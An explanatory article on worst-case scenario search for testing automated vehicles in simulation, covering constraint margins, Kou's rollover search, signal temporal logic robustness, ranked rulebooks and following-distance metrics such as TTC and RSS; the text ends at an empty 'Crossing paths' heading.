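# Worst-case scenario search for autonomous vehicles, measured by margins to constraint violation

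## What is worst-case scenario search, and why is it used?

Worst-case scenario search tests an automated vehicle in simulation. A program runs the vehicle through a traffic situation, measures how close it came to breaking a rule it should always keep, changes the situation in a direction that looks more dangerous, and runs it again. After hundreds or thousands of runs, the engineers have some situations the vehicle handles badly, and they can replay each one to see what went wrong. The method has roots in control engineering, where researchers in the 1990s used it to look for steering inputs that would overturn a truck. Researchers now apply it to whole driving systems, and they mostly vary the behaviour of other people on the road.

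How to test such vehicles is also a regulatory question. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation is based on a safety case, which means the manufacturer has to assemble the argument and evidence that the system is safe. Autonomous Vehicle International lists simulation, track testing and real-world trials as the sources of that evidence. Of these, only simulation lets a developer crash the vehicle many times in a few hours.

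### A cut-in and its parts

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway when a slower car in the next lane moves in front of it, a manoeuvre called a cut-in. The automated car under test is the *ego vehicle*. The *scenario* is the road layout, the starting positions and speeds, and everything the other car does over the next few seconds. The tester might describe it by the gap d at the moment of the cut-in and the closing speed v, which is how much faster the ego vehicle is going. If the tester allows gaps from 12 to 40 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 8 m/s, those ranges make up the *scenario space*.

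The ranges should reflect the vehicle's *operational design domain* (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which its maker intends it to drive itself. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft UN regulation, a manufacturer must describe conditions including geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A bad result on ice does not count against a vehicle that its maker restricts to dry motorways. It is more common, and easier to overlook, for the search to cover too little of the ODD. A scenario space defined by two numbers, with no rain, no bend and no third car, covers only a small part of any real ODD.

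An *operating constraint* is a condition that the ego vehicle must keep throughout the run. Here, let it be a gap of at least 2 metres to the car ahead. The *margin* is a signed number for how far the run stayed from breaking the constraint, and it turns negative once the constraint is broken. If the ego vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed, the margin in metres is

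m(d, v) = d − 0.5v − v²/8 − 2.

A cut-in at 20 metres with a closing speed of 8 m/s leaves 8 metres at the closest point, so the margin is 6. At 13 metres the cars come within a metre of each other and the margin is −1, a failure without a collision. At 12 metres the bumpers touch. (Real constraints involve several signals at once and need more careful scoring than a subtraction.)

### The search problem

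Write x for a scenario, X for the scenario space and m(x) for the margin of the simulated run. The problem is then to find

x* = argmin m(x), over all x in X,

the permitted scenario with the lowest margin. In the example anyone can read it off the formula: the shortest gap with the highest closing speed, d = 12 and v = 8.

A real driving system has no such formula. Its behaviour comes from large amounts of software, some of it learned from data, and often the tester can only run the simulator and note the result. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box when its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. They use a cost c(x) instead of the margin and count a run as a failure when the cost drops below a threshold ε, so subtracting ε from the cost gives a margin. The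 alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every permitted scenario, but it needs a model of the system's internals and often scales poorly to large systems.

A black-box search returns the *worst case found*, which is the lowest-margin scenario among those it tried. That scenario's margin is never below the true minimum over X, so within the simulator an unfinished search can make the vehicle look safer than it is, but not less safe.

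### Any failure, the worst failure, and how often

People use "finding failures" for several jobs that have different answers.

*Falsification* means finding one run that breaks the constraint. In the cut-in example, the search could stop at d = 13, v = 8, where the margin is −1. One run is enough because the constraint is a statement that some bad event never happens, which a single counterexample refutes. Corso and colleagues call such a statement a safety property.

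Finding the worst failure means continuing the search to the lowest margin, which is at the corner at 12 metres. A worst-case search also gives a useful result when no scenario breaks the constraint. If the tester caps the closing speed at 4 m/s, for example, every permitted cut-in satisfies the constraint, and the search finds that the lowest margin is a comfortable 6 metres. The tester would learn from a falsification search only that it had found no violation.

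Unlike the other two jobs, estimating how often failures occur requires a probability p(x) for each scenario. The failure probability is the total probability of all scenarios with a negative margin. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, every cut-in at less than 14 metres fails, so the failure probability depends on how often drivers cut in that close at that speed, which a search for low margins can't determine.

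Corso and colleagues list three tasks: falsification, estimating failure probability, and finding the *most likely* failure, which is the scenario with the highest p(x) among those that fail. They do not list finding the worst failure, which can be very different from the most likely one. For example, if drivers cut in at 14 metres more often than at 12, the most likely failure lies near the edge of the failing region, where the ego vehicle only just breaks the rule.

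The jobs are easy to confuse because they use similar methods. A falsification program usually minimises the cost and stops once it falls below the threshold. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a single method that searches for failures, identifies the most likely one and estimates the failure probability. Still, an engineer fixing a braking fault can work from one failing run, while someone deciding whether to certify the vehicle will want the failure probability.

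### Why fixed manoeuvres are not enough

The older way to test a vehicle's stability is to put it through a standard manoeuvre that is the same, or nearly the same, for every vehicle. In 1998 Ma instead computed worst cases for articulated vehicles, such as trucks with trailers, to study how they roll over and jackknife. Kou (2010), in *Development and Evaluation of Integrated Chassis Control Systems*, applied the idea to simulations of two SUVs without stability control, searching for the smallest steering angle that would overturn each one at a given speed. The standard manoeuvres could not have supplied those figures, because they caused no rollovers above 110 km/h. A tester who relied on them might conclude that an SUV gets harder to overturn as it goes faster.

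The gap is less mysterious than it looks. For a linear vehicle model, one whose response doubles when the steering doubles, there is a closed formula for the worst input, which Kou takes from earlier work by Jayasuriya. Let h(t) be the impulse response, the roll that follows a single brief flick of the wheel. The roll at time T is the sum of the responses to all the steering w(t) up to then:

roll(T) = ∫ h(T − t) w(t) dt, from t = 0 to T.

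If the steering may not exceed δ in either direction, the integral is largest when w(t) stays at the limit and always has the same sign as h(T − t), which gives δ∫|h|. A step input, in which the driver turns the wheel to the limit and holds it there, gives only δ∫h, because the swings to the left cancel part of the swings to the right. The worst steering input for a linear vehicle therefore switches from one limit to the other in time with the vehicle's own sway. Since each vehicle sways differently, no single manoeuvre is the worst for all of them. Real vehicles are far from linear close to rollover, so the formula gives at best a good first guess there, and a numerical search is needed to improve on it.

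Worst-case scenario search can be set up with one player or two. In the one-player version, the vehicle and its controller are fixed, and the computer chooses only the disturbance, such as the driver's steering, to do the most harm. The two-player version, which Kou traces to Ma, is a game in which one player chooses the disturbance to maximize the harm and the other chooses the control action to minimize it, each taking the other into account. The one-player version tests an existing controller, while the two-player version is closer to a design tool because it indicates how much of the danger the best available control could remove. Kou used the one-player version, which also suits testing driving software, since the software stays fixed during the search.

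### Kou's chassis controllers

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding or tipping. By the time of Kou's thesis, manufacturers had found that they could calibrate ESC to keep the wheels on the ground in the rollover test of the US road safety agency, NHTSA, without redesigning the vehicle. Kou compares this to an exam whose questions the students have seen beforehand.

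His worst-case evaluation divides a few seconds of driving into time points and treats the steering angle at each point as an unknown. An optimiser proposes a set of angles, the commercial vehicle simulator CarSim runs them, and the optimiser uses the roll angle to choose the next set. The angles and their rate of change have to stay within the limits of NHTSA's test manoeuvres, so the search cannot steer further or faster than the standard test does. In one comparison, the vehicle did not roll over in NHTSA's fishhook test, a sharp turn followed by a sharp turn the other way, but it did roll over in the manoeuvre the optimiser found, at a speed 10 km/h lower.

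Kou then compared ways of preventing rollover in a large SUV. The table gives the largest roll angle at starting speeds of 80, 90, 100 and 110 km/h.

| Rollover control in Kou's SUV | NHTSA manoeuvres | Searched manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension damping only | Rollover at all four speeds | Rollover at all four speeds |
| Braking one wheel, with anti-lock brakes | 10.1°, 11.2°, 13.4°, 13.1° | Rollover at all four speeds |
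| Braking several wheels, with anti-lock brakes | 9.5°, 10.0°, rollover, rollover | Rollover at all four speeds |
| Braking several wheels, wheels free to lock | 9.1°, 9.9°, 10.7°, 11.0° | 10.2°, 10.8°, 10.8°, 11.3° |

The most important result is in the second row, where a controller that passed the standard manoeuvres at every speed failed the search at every speed. Kou also took the steering sequence that had defeated single-wheel braking and replayed it against the version that brakes several wheels with anti-lock brakes. The sequence did no harm, and only a fresh search against that controller exposed its weakness. Worst cases found for earlier controllers are therefore a poor test of a new one, for much the same reason that the standard manoeuvres are.

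The last row warrants more caution, because both of Kou's optimisers search locally and can stop at a scenario that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall. For a mid-size SUV at 80 km/h, he tried five kinds of starting guess. Four of them, including both NHTSA manoeuvres, led to between 13.8 and 14.7 degrees of roll. The fifth, built from the impulse response, led to a rollover. Without the fifth, the worst case found would have been 14.7 degrees. The 11.3 degrees in the table is likewise the worst that Kou found, in simulation, for one vehicle model.

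### From steering inputs to other road users

Kou's optimiser needed little from the simulator beyond a score for each steering sequence, so the same method works for almost any system that a computer can simulate. Corso and colleagues describe a widely used benchmark in which the search varies the throttle and brake inputs to an automatic transmission to find runs in which it breaks a speed threshold or changes gear too often. They also review searches on driving systems, covering lane following, intersections, lane changes and platoons of vehicles. In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) tests a rule-based driving policy at a crosswalk with a pedestrian and at a T-junction with several vehicles. Kou used the roll angle as the score, but the usual score is now the miss distance, which is the closest the ego vehicle came to any other road user.

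In Kou's simulations, the search applies harmful steering directly to the vehicle. An automated car steers itself, so the search can influence it only through the surrounding traffic. The car also responds to each move, and may brake early enough to prevent the failure the search was working toward. The space of possible scenarios is also much larger. If another driver can brake, hold speed or accelerate at each half-second for five seconds, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and a second such driver brings the total to about 3.5 billion. When failures are rare, drawing scenarios at random wastes most of the runs, which is the practical reason for using the margin to choose them.

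Developers must also decide which scenarios the search may consider. In his rollover comparison of two SUVs, Kou limited the steering wheel to an angle of 290 degrees and a rate of 1,000 degrees per second, both taken from a published test specification. Nobody publishes a comparable limit for how badly other drivers may behave, so some researchers build one into the score. Qin and colleagues, in work from 2019 cited by Corso and colleagues, penalise scenarios in which the other vehicles break a set of rules, which keeps those vehicles roughly within traffic law. Without some such restriction, the scenario with the lowest margin is usually one in which another car swerves into the side of the ego vehicle, which teaches a developer very little.

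## How is closeness to breaking a constraint measured?

In an example cut-in, the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and the other car at 12 m/s. The ego vehicle takes half a second to react, and the gap shrinks by 4 metres in that time. The ego vehicle then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the gap shrinks by another 8²/(2 × 6) = 5.33 metres. The smallest gap is therefore the starting gap minus 9.33 metres. If the constraint is again a gap of at least 2 metres, starting gaps of 25, 12 and 10 metres give margins of 13.67, 0.67 and −1.33 metres. The last run breaks the constraint without a collision, since the bumpers stay at least 67 centimetres apart.

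A pass-or-fail test would reduce these results to pass, pass, fail. It would not distinguish the two passes, although the closest distance between the cars was 15.67 metres in one and 2.67 metres in the other. The two passes alone would not show whether the search should shorten or lengthen the starting gap. The margin, however, fell by 13 metres when the starting gap was shortened by 13 metres. A straight line through the two points reaches zero at a starting gap of 11.33 metres, so the next run should start just below that.

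Margins help most when failures are rare. If a failure requires four independent conditions, each met in one run in 23, only about four runs in a million fail. All the others return the same pass, which doesn't show how close each run came to failing.

### Signal temporal logic

Subtracting 2 from the smallest gap works because the constraint involves one quantity and applies all the time. Many driving rules are conditional, such as keeping 2 metres from any car in your lane, or have a deadline, such as returning to your lane within ten seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for writing such rules about quantities that change over time. The *robustness* is STL's score for how well a run satisfies a rule. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) credit the definition to Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and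 Maler (2010).

The simplest STL formula is a predicate, f(s(t)) ≥ 0, where s(t) is the recorded signals at time t and f is any function that turns them into a number, such as the gap minus 2 metres or the time to collision minus 3 seconds. Larger formulas combine predicates, and each has a rule for computing its robustness ρ from the robustness of its parts.

| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness at time t |
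|---|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f is at least zero | f(s(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both are true | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always φ, over an interval | φ is true throughout the interval | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) in the interval |
| eventually φ, over an interval | φ is true at some time in the interval | the largest ρ(φ, t′) in the interval |

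The interval's bounds are relative to t, and the robustness of a whole run is the robustness at its start. For the cut-in, the formula is "always g − 2 ≥ 0", where g is the gap. Its robustness is the smallest value of g − 2 during the run, which is the margin already calculated.

"And" takes the minimum because one false part makes the whole false. The rule for "or" follows from the rules for "not" and "and" because "φ or ψ" means the same as "not (not φ and not ψ)". If φ and ψ have robustness a and b, then "φ or ψ" has robustness −min(−a, −b), which equals max(a, b). "Always" is an "and" over every moment of the interval, and "eventually" is an "or" over the same moments.

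An aviation example from Corso and colleagues uses several of these rules together. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. If h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, the robustness is the minimum of max(h − 500, v − 100) over the flight. When the aircraft are 400 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the two terms are −100 and 50. The maximum is 50, which is positive because the vertical separation is enough by itself.

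A positive robustness means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one means it doesn't. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, treat zero as inconclusive, because a run can have a robustness of zero whether or not it satisfies the formula. For example, a gap g of exactly 2 metres satisfies "g − 2 ≥ 0" and violates the negation of that formula, but both have a robustness of zero.

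STL also has an "until" operator, for rules such as "stay behind the line until the light turns green". Koll and colleagues give the example of a signal with the values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at 0, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. The signal must stay at or above 0 until some time between 4 and 9 seconds when it is below 10. At 5 seconds it is 1 above the limit of 10, so the score is −1. At 7 seconds it is 12 below the limit, and its lowest earlier value was 3, so the score is min(12, 3) = 3. The robustness is the higher of the two scores, 3.

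If the interval contains no samples, Koll and colleagues assign "until" a robustness of −∞, and "eventually" gets the same value because they define it in terms of "until". If the simulator stops a run before the interval begins, the run therefore gets the lowest possible score, and a search would report it as the worst case found only because it ended early.

### Constraints in different units

A second constraint limits braking to 6.5 m/s², for the comfort of passengers and the safety of anyone behind. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² in every run, so the margin for this constraint is always 0.5. The vehicle must satisfy both constraints, so the rule for "and" gives each run the smaller of its two margins.

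| Starting gap | Gap margin | Braking margin | Plain minimum | Minimum after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 13.67 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 | 0.077 |
| 12 m | 0.67 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 | 0.033 |
| 10 m | −1.33 m | 0.5 m/s² | −1.33 | −0.067 |

The plain minimum of the margins is 0.5 for both safe runs, so it doesn't distinguish them any better than a pass/fail result would. The braking margin determines the score only because its value in metres per second squared is smaller than the gap margin's value in metres. Every starting gap above 11.83 metres scores 0.5, so a search that begins at 25 metres has no indication that shorter gaps are more dangerous.

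The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a typical size for its quantity. The last column of the table divides the gap margin by 20 metres and the braking margin by 6.5 m/s², which puts the three runs in the right order. However, the scaled score is still the same for every starting gap above 12.87 metres, so it would not separate a gap of 15 metres from one of 25. Nothing about cars determines which divisor is correct. Dividing the gap margin by 5 metres would make the two safe runs tie again, and it would take a divisor of about 178 metres for the score to keep changing up to a starting gap of 25 metres.

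Dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so testers who choose different scales will still agree on which runs fail. They will disagree on how the safe runs compare, and the search relies entirely on those comparisons until it finds a failure.

Corso and colleagues note that variables with large values can dominate the robustness. This happens among broken constraints, where the biggest shortfall sets the minimum. Variables with small values dominate among satisfied constraints, as the braking margin did here. Corso and colleagues also point out that normalising a variable requires knowing its range, which the tester may not know before the search.

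### Sums and separate scores

Adding the margins instead of taking the minimum removes the flat region. With the same scaling as before, the runs from 25, 12 and 10 metres have sums of 0.760, 0.110 and 0.010, so the score falls steadily as the gap shortens. But the run that broke the gap constraint now has a positive score, because the unused braking allowance outweighs the missing 1.33 metres. A search that stops at the first negative sum would miss this failure. The tester can still steer the search with the sum but must check each constraint separately to see whether a run failed.

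A weighted sum can also make some bad scenarios impossible to find. Suppose one scenario has a scaled margin of 0 on the gap and 1 on lane keeping, another has the reverse, and a third has 0.6 on both. The third is a distinct kind of bad scenario, because neither of the others has lower margins on both constraints. But for any positive weights that add up to one, at least one of the first two scores 0.5 or less while the third scores 0.6, so a search for the lowest sum never returns the third. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, list this among the drawbacks of weighted sums. They add that good weights vary between scenarios, that people easily misinterpret them, and that they often require normalisation, which brings back the scale problem. Weighted sums are still popular. According to Chang and colleagues,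 the driving benchmarks CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM all use weights to combine collision avoidance, clearance, progress and comfort into a single cost.

The tester can avoid the scale problem by keeping a separate score for each constraint. The search then compares metres only with metres, and in the cut-in example it can follow the gap margin down from 13.67 even though the braking margin stays constant. However, there may be no single worst case. If one scenario has a poor gap margin and another a poor lane margin, neither is worse overall, and the search has to return both. The list is manageable with two constraints but can become very long with ten or twenty. Zhang and colleagues (2019, cited by Corso and colleagues) compute the robustness of each variable separately and use an algorithm to choose which one to reduce at each step.

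### Priority orders and violation scores

Separate scores treat crossing a lane marking and hitting a pedestrian as equally serious. Most people would consider hitting a pedestrian worse, and would want a car to leave its lane if that were the only way to miss someone. A *rulebook*, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a set of rules ranked by importance. The ranking replaces the weights, so nobody has to decide how many centimetres of lane departure equal one metre of clearance.

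To compare two runs by rank, one still needs to know how badly each broke a given rule. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, give each rule a violation score between 0 and 1, with 0 for a run that satisfies it. Their rule for pedestrians requires a clearance of d₁ + ηv, which grows with the car's speed v. If the actual distance d is too short, the violation at that moment is

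((d₁ + ηv − d) / (d₁ + ηv_max))².

The denominator is the clearance the rule requires at the car's top speed, so the units cancel. Each pedestrian's score comes from the worst moment of the run, and the total is the square root of the average over all pedestrians.

An earlier conference paper, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), set d₁ to 1 metre, η to 0.067 seconds and the top speed to 10 m/s. A car passing a pedestrian at 10 m/s must therefore leave 1.67 metres. If it leaves only 0.67 metres, the violation is (1/1.67)² = 0.36 and the total score is 0.60. Adding a second pedestrian on the far pavement, well out of the way, lowers the total to 0.42, although the car drove no better. This would steer a search that could add pedestrians away from adding them.

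The conference paper scores the speed limit by an average over time instead of the worst moment, so the result depends on the length of the recording. Driving at 9 m/s for one second where the limit is 7 m/s scores 0.063 in a ten-second run and 0.045 in a twenty-second run. A more basic limitation for search is that all these scores are zero until the car breaks a rule, so a near miss scores the same as an empty road. Xiao and colleagues designed the scores to compare violations, and a search for a first violation would also need the signed margins.

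Xiao and colleagues compare two runs by the most important rule each one broke. The run whose rule ranks lower in importance is better. If the two rules have equal rank, the run with the lower violation score is better. If the scores are also equal, the comparison moves on to less important rules. A worst-case search would use the same order and look for the run that ranks worst.

Strict ranking can give odd results when the violation of the higher-priority constraint is tiny. In one case, a car passes a parked vehicle with a violation score of 0.01 for its clearance from moving traffic and 0.025 for leaving its lane. An alternative run keeps the full clearance but scores 0.028 for leaving its lane and 0.742 for driving below the minimum speed. Under the conference paper's formula and parameters, a car would score 0.742 if it drove at less than 0.8 m/s throughout, where the minimum is 3 m/s.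 The alternative run ranks as better because clearance outranks speed and the first run's clearance score is above zero.

Halder and colleagues make the same objection with an example in which a run with costs of 3.005 and 100 beats one with costs of 3.006 and 2, because a difference of 0.001 on the more important rule makes the other rule irrelevant. They instead sort violations into levels, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count as the same and exceeding it by 10 km/h as worse. They then combine the levels into a single binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In their example of overtaking a broken-down car, the collision level is 0 or 1, the progress level runs from 0 to 6 and the lane level from 0 to 3. The number 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane ranks runs exactly as the priority order does. The best manoeuvre has levels of 0, 1 and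 1 and scores 5, while the one that violates the collision rule has levels of 1, 4 and 0 and scores 48.

Halder and colleagues built this score for a planner that minimizes it, and a search for bad scenarios could maximize it. However, all violations within a level get the same value, so the levels create new flat regions.

ScenicRules, a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, has 19 rules, ranging from collisions to passenger comfort, and gives each run an *error value* based on the rules it breaks. Each broken rule adds 2^m to the error value, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. With four rules of weights 8, 4, 1 and 1, a run that breaks the first and one of the last two scores 9. Breaking the top rule adds more than breaking all the others together, which adds only 6. Because the error value depends only on which rules were broken, a clearance that is a centimetre short adds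 as much as one that is a metre short. The benchmark also has a separate violation score for each rule, which measures the size of the breach.

Chang and colleagues tested a rule-based planner and a learned driving policy on 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between 76.6% and 99.3% of runs broke at least one rule, depending on which system was driving and the type of scenario. With that many rules, breaking one is close to normal, so the number of failed runs is a poor measure of danger. In ordinary scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner broke a rule in 76.6% of runs and the learned policy in 96.9%. Their average error values, on a scale from 0 to 1, were almost the same at 0.127 and 0.134, which suggests that many of the learned policy's extra failures involved low-ranking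 rules.

### Smoothing and averaging

The robustness of an "always" formula depends only on the moment of the run when the margin is smallest and, if there are several constraints, only on the tightest constraint at that moment. Small changes elsewhere don't affect the score. When a different constraint becomes the tightest, the slope of the score can change abruptly, which makes gradient-based optimisers harder to use.

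One answer is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. A common one, for margins m₁, m₂ and so on, is

−(1/k) ln(e^(−k m₁) + e^(−k m₂) + …),

which approaches the true minimum as k grows. With k = 10 and the unscaled margins, the cut-ins from 25 and 12 metres score 0.500 and 0.483, so the tie is gone but the difference is slight. With k = 1 the difference is much larger, but the 12-metre run now scores −0.113, although it satisfied both constraints. The error also grows with the number of terms. For an "always" formula with 100 recorded moments and k = 10, it can reach ln(100)/10 = 0.46.

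Halder and colleagues call a measure *sound* if a score of zero or more guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, and *reverse sound* if a negative score guarantees a violation. The ordinary minimum has both properties. The smooth minimum above is never higher than the true one, so it remains sound, but it can raise false alarms. Testers can tolerate these because checking an alarm against the exact robustness takes almost no computation once the run is recorded.

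Averaging over time addresses a different weakness: robustness based on the peak violation ignores how long the violation lasts. In the overtaking example, two of the manoeuvres cross the lane boundary by the same maximum distance, so the lane rule gives them the same robustness even though only one returns to the lane. An average over time would distinguish them. But averaging can understate a violation when it is also applied to constraints joined by "and". In an example from Halder and colleagues, one constraint has a robustness of −100 and another has 0.1, and an averaging measure called power-mean robustness returns −50. Satisfying an unrelated constraint halves the reported violation, much as the distant pedestrian diluted the clearance score.

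Their own measure adds the remaining duration of a violation to its size, separately for each predicate, and uses the ordinary minimum and maximum everywhere else. It is sound and reverse sound. But it requires a weight to convert time into the predicate's units, so the tester again has to choose a scale.

### Getting the constraint right

All of this assumes that the formula expresses what the tester meant. The 2-metre gap should apply only to a car in the ego vehicle's lane, because otherwise every car that overtakes in the next lane would count as a violation. In STL, "if the other car is in the lane, the gap is at least 2 metres" becomes "the other car is not in the lane, or the gap is at least 2 metres". Suppose the other car has intruded 10 centimetres into the lane and the gap is 1.33 metres too short. The two parts have robustness of −0.1 and −1.33, and "or" takes the larger, so the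 run scores −0.1. The score makes the failure look trivial because moving the other car 10 centimetres sideways would have removed it. The run is correctly classed as a violation, but a worst-case search would rank it as milder than one with the other car fully in the lane and the gap 20 centimetres too short.

A score can also stop increasing while the violation gets worse. For the rule that the car must stay on the drivable area, Chang and colleagues first measure how much of the car's outline is off the road. Once the whole car has left the road, this area can't grow, so a car one metre off the road would score the same as one fifty metres off. To distinguish these cases, they add the square of the distance from the road.

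They also checked how much the wording matters, using a dataset in which people had compared pairs of driving trajectories in 92 scenarios. Their ranked rules agreed with the majority on about 81% of pairs, a good result given that the median annotator did so about 84% of the time. They then changed one definition at a time. Adding up all the clearance shortfalls in a run, instead of taking the largest, reversed the preferred trajectory in 6 pairs. Testing whether the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road reversed 69 and lowered the agreement to 79%. In another 171 cases, this second change altered which rule decided the comparison, so an engineer using the results to decide what to fix could work on a different fault.

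Some disagreements with the annotators came from factors the rules left out. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rules favoured changing lanes to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the shortfall. The clearance rule considers only the distance, regardless of who reduced it.

Xiao and colleagues encountered another kind of omission. In a scenario with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who had just got out of it, their controller produced a run that broke only the lowest-ranked rule, which set a minimum speed. The car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there. The researchers call this undesirable and suggest adding a rule about reaching the destination, ranked above lane keeping. A search for small gaps would probably not expose the missing rule, because a car can stay stopped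 behind a parked vehicle and still keep an adequate gap.

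## Which severity metrics rank the scenarios, and do they agree?

Researchers often rank scenarios by danger using a *severity metric*, such as the time left before a collision, instead of a margin. Traffic engineers developed several of these metrics in the 1970s to study human drivers, and they are now also used as scores in search programs. *AuthSim* (2025), which describes a scenario generator, lists time to collision, time to brake and required deceleration as the classic objectives.

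The choice of metric can change which scenario ranks as worst. This example uses one moment from each of three invented runs in which the ego vehicle follows another car on a straight road. In run A, it drives at 30 m/s, 9 metres behind a car going at the same speed. In run B, it drives at 15 m/s and closes at 10 m/s on a car 20 metres ahead. In run C, it drives at 5 m/s and closes at 4 m/s on a car 6 metres ahead. In the table, d is the gap, v the ego vehicle's speed and w the closing speed.

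| Metric | Formula | Run A | Run B | Run C | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | d | 9 m | 20 m | 6 m | C, A, B |
| Time headway | d / v | 0.3 s | 1.33 s | 1.2 s | A, C, B |
| Time to collision | d / w | none | 2 s | 1.5 s | C, B, A |
| Required deceleration | w² / (2d) | 0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.33 m/s² | B, C, A |
| Gap minus RSS safe distance | d − d_min | −30.1 m | −7.5 m | 0.3 m | A, B, C |

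Three runs can be put in six different orders, and these five metrics produce five of them.

### Following another car

The *minimum distance* is the smallest gap during a run, in metres. It doesn't account for speed, which is why the slow car in run C ranks as the most dangerous. It is also the same for a car one metre away in the next lane as for a wall one metre ahead.

*Time headway* is the number of seconds the ego vehicle needs to reach the other car's current position. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, reports that regulators in several countries use it for recommended following distances and for fines. Headway doesn't depend on the other car's speed, so Run A would score 0.3 seconds whether the car ahead was keeping pace or standing still.

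*Time to collision* (TTC) is the number of seconds until the two cars touch if both hold their current speed. It has no finite value in run A because the gap isn't closing. A search that minimises TTC would therefore rate a car tailgating at 108 km/h as perfectly safe, although that car would have almost no time to react if the one ahead braked.

*Required deceleration* is the constant braking, in m/s², that would just prevent a collision if the other car held its speed. A car braking at a rate a needs a distance of w²/(2a) to lose a closing speed of w. Setting that distance equal to the gap d gives a = w²/(2d), or w/(2 × TTC). Because the metric depends on closing speed as well as TTC, it ranks runs B and C differently from TTC alone. Run C has less time left, but the ego vehicle has only 4 m/s to lose, compared with 10 m/s in run B.

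The formula assumes that the ego vehicle brakes at once, and it doesn't account for future braking by the other car. In run A the required deceleration is zero, but it jumps to 8 m/s² when the car ahead brakes at that rate. The formula also leaves out grip, which the *brake threat number* includes by dividing the required deceleration by the maximum the car can achieve. Run B scores 0.31 on a dry road that allows 8 m/s² and 1.25 on ice that allows 2 m/s². Any value above 1 means that braking alone can't prevent the crash.

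Published versions of a metric don't always match. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) prints the formula for required deceleration without the 2 in the denominator, which would give run B a value of 5 m/s² instead of 2.5. It counts a moment as critical when required deceleration exceeds a threshold, which it varies from 2 to 5 m/s², so the missing 2 matters as much as the choice of threshold. For TTC, it tries thresholds from 1 to 4 seconds. Neither B nor C is critical at 1 second, but both are at 4 seconds.

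### The RSS safe distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets a minimum following distance from what might happen next. For a car following another in the same lane, the distance in metres is

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2c),

or zero if the result is negative. Here u is the speed of the car ahead and c is the hardest it might brake. The ego vehicle takes ρ seconds to respond, may still be accelerating at a during that time, and then brakes at no less than b. The first three terms add up to the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop, and the last is the distance in which the car ahead could stop.

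The table uses a response time of half a second, with a, b and c at 2, 6 and 8 m/s². Run A needs a gap of 39.1 metres but has only 9. Run C is the only run that keeps a safe distance, with a gap of 6 metres against the required 5.7. RSS allows for sudden braking by the car ahead, so it shows the danger in run A that TTC and required deceleration miss.

The result depends heavily on the assumed limits. If the car ahead can brake at only 6 m/s², the safe distance in run A drops from 39.1 to 20.3 metres. Westhofen and colleagues add that RSS overlooks certain cases involving braking, road surfaces and slopes, and that it leaves out errors in what the vehicle perceives. The metric they derive from it is also only a yes or no: a situation is dangerous when the distances along and across the road are both too short. A search does better with the signed difference d − d_min, which is a margin in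 the sense of the previous section. (RSS also has rules about who is to blame for a crash, which is a separate use.)

### From one moment to a whole run

Headway, TTC and required deceleration each give a value for every moment, and the tester must reduce these to one score per run, usually the worst value. *Time exposed TTC* instead adds up the time TTC spends below a threshold, and *time integrated TTC* also accounts for how far below the threshold TTC falls.

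Suppose the threshold is 2 seconds. In one run TTC falls to 1.4 seconds for a tenth of a second, and in another it stays at 1.6 seconds for three seconds. The first run is worse by lowest TTC, but the second is worse by both time exposed TTC (3 seconds against 0.1) and time integrated TTC (1.2 against 0.06). Westhofen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say in general which way of combining the values is best, because the comparative experiments are missing.

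### Crossing paths

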